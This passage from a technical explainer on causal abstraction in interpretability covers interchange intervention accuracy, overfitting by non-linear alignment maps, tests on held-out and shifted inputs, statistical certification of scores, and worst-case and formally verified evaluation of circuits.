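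Another experiment used a task with two algorithms that always give the same answer. With three true-or-false conditions $a$, $b$ and $c$, one algorithm computes "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", and the other computes "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm internally and another to use the second, so they knew the right explanation of each. With rotations, from the second layer, the right algorithm got a perfect score in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference between the right and wrong algorithms' scores almost vanished.

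A flexible enough alignment map can fit either algorithm's labels. The choice of pairs doesn't explain this, since the algorithms could be distinguished on the same pairs when the maps were rotations. Section three's limit on how far two scores can differ doesn't apply here, because it covered competing algorithms tested at the same place in the network, and here each algorithm gets its own map.

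Sutter and colleagues tested the indirect object task on Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task. A non-linear map nevertheless reached an IIA of 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, because the only possible answers were the first tokens of the two names.

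These untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. A perfect IIA is possible because the map can supply the right answer after each swap. It can't do this when an input is its own source, because $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ then cancel and the model gives its usual answer. Such pairs are normally the weakest test of an explanation, but here they would show that the model can't do the task.

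Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

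Simpler maps were enough when the model had learned more. The rotation's score also roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it depends more on what the model does than on what the map can do. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, though, so they may also partly learn the task.

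Allowing only rotations would avoid the problem but miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, and evidence is growing that some networks store variables this way. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend rotations when there is reason to expect that the network stores variables linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

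### New pairs and new kinds of input

Testing on pairs that weren't used in training is the usual protection against overfitting, and it does catch memorisation. A third high-level model for hierarchical equality stores the first object and does everything else in the last step. Non-linear maps for this model scored about 50 per cent on test pairs. With 1.28 million training pairs, they never exceeded 55 per cent on the training pairs either. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 pairs, its IIA on those pairs was over 99 per cent. Judged by that score alone, the network would appear to store the first object.

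Held-out pairs can also show that a rotation fails, as when the alignment for a city's language scored 14.3 per cent in RAVEL. But the strength of this test depends on how the held-out pairs differ from the training pairs. In Feucht and colleagues' weekday task, all the pairs came from about 70 prompts, so each prompt served as a base in about 51 training pairs. The test pairs were new combinations of prompts that had almost certainly all appeared in training.

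In the main indirect object experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and evaluation, but the names could overlap. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the two sets. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation still scored reasonably high.

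In the main text, they report only that the map fails to generalise to new names, so readers could think the trained model failed too. The results in the appendix support a more useful conclusion, that changing the names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. With random weights, the map probably has to learn separately for each name which states make the model output it. The trained model's later layers can already output whichever name the context calls for, so the map only has to redirect them.

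| What is new in the test | Example | What a high score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing | Feucht and colleagues' weekday questions | Memorised pairs |
| The sentence | Main split of Sutter and colleagues | Memorised sentences |
| The names | Second split of Sutter and colleagues | A map fitted to particular names |
| A relation between inputs | Addition with X ≠ Z, after training on X = Z | An alignment that works only when X = Z |

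The last row matters because held-out pairs have the same regularities as the distribution they come from. Suppose the addition network represents Y + Z, but a researcher trains DAS to find X + Y using only problems with X = Z. The two sums give identical labels on these problems, so DAS can find the subspace for Y + Z and reach an IIA of 100 per cent. Held-out problems with X = Z would also give 100 per cent, however many there were. On pairs drawn from all 1,000 problems, the same alignment would score about 6.7 per cent.

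A low score on such a shifted set may mean that the high-level model is wrong, or that training picked the wrong subspace, as it could in the two-input network when one pair was missing. Retraining on the wider set helps to tell these apart. In the addition example, a rotation that still fails after retraining is evidence against X + Y, at least at that layer and subspace size. With an unrestricted map, a good score after retraining means little until the map also passes on another kind of input it hasn't seen.

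Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction. Their name test supports this, but it only compared a trained model with an untrained one, using a single algorithm. It is still unclear whether new kinds of input would also distinguish the right algorithm from a wrong one in the same trained network. The two-algorithm experiment is well suited to testing this because the right answers are known, but its test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs.

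### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

There is separate evidence that alignments learned on familiar inputs carry some information about unfamiliar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such alignments to predict when a language model's answer will be wrong.

The study covers five tasks, including indirect object identification, RAVEL and deciding whether an item's price lies between two bounds. For each task, Huang and colleagues made one familiar set of inputs and several unfamiliar ones. To make the unfamiliar sets, they either changed details irrelevant to the task, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, or used new values, such as names from another language. The models were less accurate on the unfamiliar sets.

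Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. The high-level models came from earlier studies, and DAS located their variables using familiar inputs. The method then tests each new input as follows:

1. Run the model on the new input, and record its answer and the state of the located variable.
2. Copy that state into several familiar base inputs.
3. Average the probability that the patched model gives to the recorded answer.

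If the probability is high, the method predicts that the original answer was right, because a model using its normal mechanism should produce the same answer from the same variable in any background. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new input. A second method, value probing, learns the boundaries between the variable's possible values on familiar inputs and measures where the new input falls relative to them.

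Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations not chosen for their causal role. They scored each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On familiar inputs, the causal methods were about as good as confidence scores or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, the causal methods did significantly better than the alternatives, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

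An alignment that only encoded accidents of its training pairs would be unlikely to help on new currencies and names, so this result is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because DAS uses rotations. It also doesn't show that the alignments had high IIA on unfamiliar inputs. The method is useful because the swap sometimes doesn't have the expected effect, and those failures tend to coincide with wrong answers.

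The result is better evidence of where a variable is than of what it represents. Huang and colleagues explain the method with a simple case in which one variable lies between input and output, and the patched model should repeat its own answer to the new input. A subspace that carried the final answer would also pass this check, as the complete sum did at every layer of the addition network.

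## How can a result be reported and checked so that the choice of pairs is visible?

Every IIA estimates an average over some population of swaps, but researchers often report the number without defining the population. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that they declare it first. They choose a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ for the inputs and a distribution $\Pi$ for the interventions, and the quantity they want to know is then

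$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\; I\sim\Pi}\big[\,Y(X,I)\,\big]$$

where $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for a single run. In an interchange intervention, $X$ is the base, and $I$ consists of a source input and a choice of which values to swap. (Asiaee calls the base the "source" and the source the "donor".) If $Y$ is 1 when the network and the high-level model disagree, then $\theta$ is the failure rate and IIA is $1-\theta$.

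The formula draws the base and the intervention independently, so it doesn't fit a test that matches each source to its base. For such a test, $X$ can stand for the base-source pair, as it does in Asiaee's treatment of activation patching, and the pairing rule becomes part of $\mathcal{D}$.

### Intervals that allow repeated checking

If a researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

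$$|\hat\theta-\theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

In practice, people look at the score after 100 swaps, run some more if it is borderline, and stop when it looks good. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, so the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the permitted 5 per cent error among all possible looks. The look after swap $n$ gets

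$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

Because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, these shares add up to $\delta$ even over infinitely many looks. The chance that any interval ever misses the true value is therefore at most 5 per cent, and the researcher may stop at any point. The intervals are wider as a result, and after 1,000 swaps the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

A method based on betting gives narrower intervals. For each possible failure rate $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that $m$ is wrong. Each swap multiplies the gambler's money by $1+\lambda(Y-m)$, where $\lambda$ is a bet chosen before the result is known. If $m$ is the true rate, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most one in 20. The researcher discards $m$ if the money reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

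Asiaee limits $\lambda$ to between −½ and ½, so a gambler betting against a failure rate of 10 per cent can gain at most 5 per cent each time a swap passes. At that rate, the gambler's money takes 62 passes in a row to exceed 20. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting method needed 64 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 0.90 for a network compared with an unchanged copy of itself. This is slightly more than 62 because the first bet is zero. The method that divides the error among looks needed 889 swaps.

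Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checked every ten swaps and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Across 500 runs of each set-up, the wider intervals always contained the true failure rate. The betting intervals contained it in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, and Asiaee reports that this was never below the guaranteed level.

These guarantees apply to one explanation chosen in advance. If someone tests all seven models of the addition task at each of GPT-2's 12 layers and reports the best, any of the 84 scores could be high by chance. The simplest correction that Asiaee suggests gives each test an 84th of the permitted error. With 1,000 swaps fixed in advance, this widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points. The swaps also have to be different from those used to train the alignment.

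### Looking for failures without changing the claim

A tester who has seen a few failures will want to try more swaps like them. Averaging the results would then exaggerate the failure rate. Asiaee's solution is to draw from a mixture of the declared distribution $\Pi$ and any distribution $\tilde q$ the tester likes, and to weight each result by how much the mixture over- or under-represents that swap:

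$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q,\qquad w(I)=\frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1 per cent of $\Pi$ and always fails, while all other swaps pass. If the tester reserves 30 per cent of the draws for this kind and takes the rest from $\Pi$, it makes up $0.7\times0.01+0.3=30.7$ per cent of the test. Each failure has a weight of $0.01/0.307\approx0.033$, so the weighted failure rate is still 1 per cent on average. The tester sees a failure about every three swaps instead of every 100, but the claim is still about $\Pi$. The tester can also change $\tilde q$ during the test, as long as each choice is made before the result it affects.

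The guarantee allows this only for interventions, so a tester may favour particular sources but must still draw bases at random from $\mathcal{D}$. The same weighting could in principle extend to bases, but Asiaee's theorem doesn't cover that case.

Adaptive sampling didn't save effort in Asiaee's main comparison, which ran each method five times. To show that a poor explanation had an IIA below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 swaps, while the adaptive sampler, which learned from past failures, needed 118. To show that a better explanation reached 0.90, random sampling needed 1,217 and the adaptive sampler 3,800. But the comparison is a weak test of searching for failures. In the first task, nearly half of all swaps failed, so failures were easy to find without adapting. The adaptive sampler also updated only once every 100 swaps, so most of its runs ended shortly after the first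 update.

### The same networks at two swap probabilities

Asiaee's experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits shows how much $\Pi$ can matter. The original network has two hidden layers of 512 units, and the proposed explanations are smaller versions that keep 64, 128 or 256 units of the second hidden layer. One method, called soft interventions, merges units using fitted linear maps. Another drops the units whose activations vary least.

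Each test uses two random images, a base and a source, and copies each retained unit's value from the source to the base with probability $p$. The test passes if the original network and the smaller one then predict the same digit. The table gives the IIA for two values of $p$.

| Units kept | Method | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Soft interventions | 0.462 | 0.929 |
| 64 | Dropping low-variance units | 0.364 | 0.633 |
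| 128 | Soft interventions | 0.483 | 0.956 |
| 128 | Dropping low-variance units | 0.493 | 0.917 |
| 256 | Soft interventions | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| 256 | Dropping low-variance units | 0.689 | 0.990 |

The columns differ only in swap probability. With 256 units, soft interventions look excellent at $p=0.1$ and poor at $p=0.5$. None of the smaller networks reached 0.90 at $p=0.5$, but five of the six in the table did at $p=0.1$.

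With 128 units, the evidence supports a difference between the two methods at $p=0.1$, but not a reversal of their order at $p=0.5$. The measured order also reverses here, but the scores at $p=0.5$ differ by only 0.010, and each has a margin of error of 0.046.

Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from mild interventions to severe ones. Neither column alone is the correct one. At $p=0$ nothing is swapped, so the test only measures whether the two networks normally give the same answer. A test at $p=0.1$ is closer to this than one at $p=0.5$, so to interpret the score of 0.984 we would also need to know how often the swaps changed the original network's answer. At $p=0.5$, about half the retained units come from each image, so a low score could partly reflect how the networks respond to unfamiliar states.

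The choice of disagreement measure also matters more under severe interventions. In a separate check, three measures gave similar results for $p$ up to 0.2. But at $p=0.5$, the share of matching digits was 0.674 and a score based on the networks' full probabilities was 0.578, with intervals that didn't overlap.

### What 1,000 passes in a row establish

If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance that 1,000 independently drawn pairs all pass is $(1-r)^{1000}$. This drops to 5 per cent when $r$ is about 0.003, so if all 1,000 pairs pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. For $n$ pairs, the bound is roughly $3/n$. The 0.3 per cent bound is much tighter than the general margin of 4.3 points because it uses the fact that every pair passed, but it holds only if the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance.

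The pairs also have to be independent. Combining 40 bases with 25 sources gives 1,000 pairs, but a single unusual base affects 25 of them, so the test provides less information than 1,000 independent pairs would.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the pairs. In the addition task, a researcher who tests only problems with X = Z can mistake X + Y for Y + Z and still get 1,000 passes. The bound of 0.3 per cent is correct for problems with X = Z, but the same explanation fails on 93.3 per cent of pairs drawn from all 1,000 problems.

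We can extend the bound to another distribution only if we know how much the two distributions differ. If no pair is more than ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, or 3 per cent here. If the new distribution includes pairs that the old one could never produce, there is no such limit.

The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to catch a rare error. If an explanation fails on a share $p$ of pairs, testing about $3/p$ independent pairs gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, checked this relationship on small transformers built to rank the tokens in a list. Their false explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in a share $1/\ell$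 of lists of length $\ell$. The number of tests needed grew in proportion to $\ell$, and they conclude that it depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

How often a test encounters a rare error depends on how the inputs are sampled. In the earlier example of a subspace that can't represent a sum above 19, the plain X + Y explanation fails for one random source in 100, so a researcher needs 299 random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of catching the error. One of the sampling methods that Méloux and colleagues use chooses each value of the high-level variable equally often. There are 19 possible sums, so a sum of 20 would come up in about one test in 19, and 56 pairs would give the same chance of catching the error.

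Testing more samples won't reveal an error if the test never disturbs the faulty part. Méloux and colleagues planted six errors in simple causal models, and IIA detected only two. Their proposed measure, the causal abstraction error, averages the disagreement over a declared distribution of interventions and also disturbs the variables that the explanation ignores. It detected all six errors, while versions of the measure that left the ignored variables alone missed two. The same researchers designed the measure and the tests, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

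### Testing circuits on their worst pairs

An explanation can have a high average score but still fail badly on some pairs. Researchers have studied this most directly with circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly perform a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls a circuit causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when all connections outside it carry values from another input.

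uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the pairs on which three published circuits do worst. They ran each circuit on a base while everything outside it received values from a source, and compared the output with the full network's ordinary output. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

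The three tasks were indirect object identification, completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned, and naming the next parameter in a description of a Python function. For each task, they combined 1,000 bases with 1,000 sources. They also ran a version that kept the original studies' stricter pairing, which for indirect object identification required both sentences to mention the same object and place.

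| Task | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | Any source | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Later year | Any source | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python parameter | Any source | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

Changing only the pairing rule raised the mean for indirect objects almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the freer rule by arguing that the published explanation of this circuit does not involve the object or the place. If those details don't matter, a source with a different object should not worsen the result. That is a fair test of the explanation, although KL divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

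The pairing rule also changed the kind of error. In eight of the ten worst pairs under the freer rule, the circuit's first choice was "them" instead of the recipient's name. "Them" would be a natural ending for the source sentences, in which a third person gives something to the two people already mentioned. Among the matched pairs, the circuit named the giver in all ten of the worst cases listed.

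Grouping the failures can suggest what an explanation has left out. The indirect object circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that other parts of the network become active in romantic contexts. Their list of the ten worst pairs is weak evidence for this, because four of them share one base sentence, but their breakdown of the full sample by object supports it. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a source with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even though the base didn't contain it.

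The years circuit did better. Its top prediction matched the full network's even on its ten worst pairs under the freer rule.

Averages on the indirect object task can look much more reassuring. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads by restoring their normal activations in a run on an altered prompt, which recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the normal preference for the right name. With betting intervals, about 100 prompt pairs were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90 per cent for each circuit. These results are compatible with the adversarial ones, because restoring a circuit is a different test from disturbing everything around it, and a certified average doesn't measure recovery on the worst pairs.

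Sampling can bound a high percentile of the results, but it can't establish the true worst case. The largest of 59 independent results is above the 95th percentile with 95 per cent probability, since $1-0.95^{59}\approx0.95$. The million pairs in each test are not independent, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as only 1,000 samples when they calculate such bounds.

The IIA of the lowest-scoring group of pairs is more useful than that of the worst single pair, provided the researcher chose the groups beforehand or checks them on new pairs. The worst single pair scores 0 whenever any pair fails.

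### Making the choice part of the definition

A definition of abstraction error can require researchers to specify their interventions. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, define the overall error as

$$e = \operatorname*{Agg}_{(X',\,Y')\in\mathcal{J}} E(X',Y')$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the assessment set. Each member specifies which high-level variables to set, $X'$, and which to observe, $Y'$. $E$ measures the disagreement between the two models for that choice, and Agg combines these errors. By default, Agg takes the largest, but it could also take the average.

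In one example, a laboratory has a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer and wants a simpler one. When the assessment set contains only the effect of smoking on a health index, the simpler model has an error of 0.385. An even simpler model has an error of 0, because its single variable leaves no effects to test. An error is therefore hard to interpret unless its assessment set is reported too. If Agg takes the largest error, adding members to $\mathcal{J}$ can raise the result but never lower it, which favors small assessment sets.

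An assessment set lists variables, not inputs, so a researcher using interchange interventions would still have to specify the bases and sources. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) also includes the inputs. It evaluates an abstraction relative to a set of interventions and a set of "environments", which are probability distributions over the quantities a model takes as given. For a neural network, those quantities are its inputs.

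They want an abstraction to hold in more than one environment, but requiring it to hold in all of them would be impractical. They therefore consider every distribution within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the observed one and minimise the average error over interventions for the worst of these distributions. Their distance is related to the earth mover's distance described earlier, but it squares how far each point moves.

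The puzzle with two equal inputs illustrates the idea, although the method of Felekis and colleagues assumes independent inputs and so wouldn't apply to it directly. The observed inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). Moving a share $s$ of them to (1,0) or (0,1) gives a distribution at distance $\sqrt{s}$, so a radius of $\epsilon$ allows up to $\epsilon^2$ of the inputs to be unequal. The false explanation fails whenever the source is one of these, so its worst IIA is $1-\epsilon^2$, which is 99 per cent for a radius of 0.1 and 75 per cent for a radius of 0.5. A researcher will therefore see the error in the worst case only if they choose a large enough radius.

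### Proofs that cover a whole region

For some small networks, a proof can replace sampling. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image classifiers using software that verifies properties of neural networks. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then use the software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

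One kind of proof fixes the values outside the circuit and holds for every input in a small region around a given image. Another fixes the base image and holds for all the values that any source in a region could supply to the rest of the network. In the second kind, the researcher chooses a region of sources instead of individual ones.

On four image datasets, circuits that had passed on sampled inputs remained accurate throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases. The proven circuits did so in every case, as the proof guarantees, and were only slightly larger. On the traffic-sign dataset, for example, they averaged 29.6 components, compared with 28.9 for the circuits tested on samples. Circuits found by replacing values outside the circuit with zeros or averages remained accurate in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases when sources could vary across a region.

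Finding a circuit with a proven guarantee for a region of inputs took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while finding one by sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The proofs cover a circuit's output but not what its parts represent, and the researcher still chooses the images, the size of the region and the tolerance.

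### What to put in a report

In a checklist, Asiaee asks researchers to report the input distribution, the intervention distribution, the score and an interval, and to disclose any adaptive sampling or selection among candidates. For interchange interventions, readers need further details to see what the pairs could have revealed.

The subspace that can't represent a sum above 19 shows why. If the network relies on it, it will also get problems such as 10 + 10 + 3 wrong without any swap. A researcher who keeps only correctly answered problems will discard every input that could expose the limit, and X + Y will score 100 per cent. A full report would look like this:

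| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input support | Three whole numbers from 1 to 10, in one prompt format |
| Filter | Dropped 10 of 1,000 problems that the network got wrong, all starting with 10 + 10 |
| Pairing rule | Base and source drawn independently |
| Discriminating pairs | About 93% against Y + Z, about 93% against an inert site, 0% against X + Y limited to 19 |
| Result | 1,000 passes out of 1,000, so a failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence |
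| Subgroups | 100% where the swap should change the answer, 100% where it shouldn't |
| Second distribution | 94.7% on unfiltered problems, with each value of X + Y equally common among the sources |

The problems that the filter discarded all have something in common, which suggests a flaw, and the scores on the second distribution reveal the failure. The main result and the subgroup scores show no sign of it. The researcher should also say when they made each choice. If they picked the filter or the pairing rule after seeing which swaps failed, readers can't interpret the interval in the usual way.

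The list of discriminating pairs can cover only rivals that someone has thought of. A researcher who had not considered a limit at 19 would have left out the 0 per cent entry, and the remaining figures in that row would have looked excellent. A second distribution can catch an unforeseen error only if it happens to include inputs that expose it.

A report also can't settle which distribution matters, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to predict the network's answers to ordinary sums might accept an explanation that fails on one problem in 100, while someone who wants to know how the network adds would not. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score accurately from determining whether the proposed abstraction captures the network's causal structure, and offers a solution only to the first problem. Méloux and colleagues similarly warn that their own measure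 can't rule out an alignment made complicated enough to pass.
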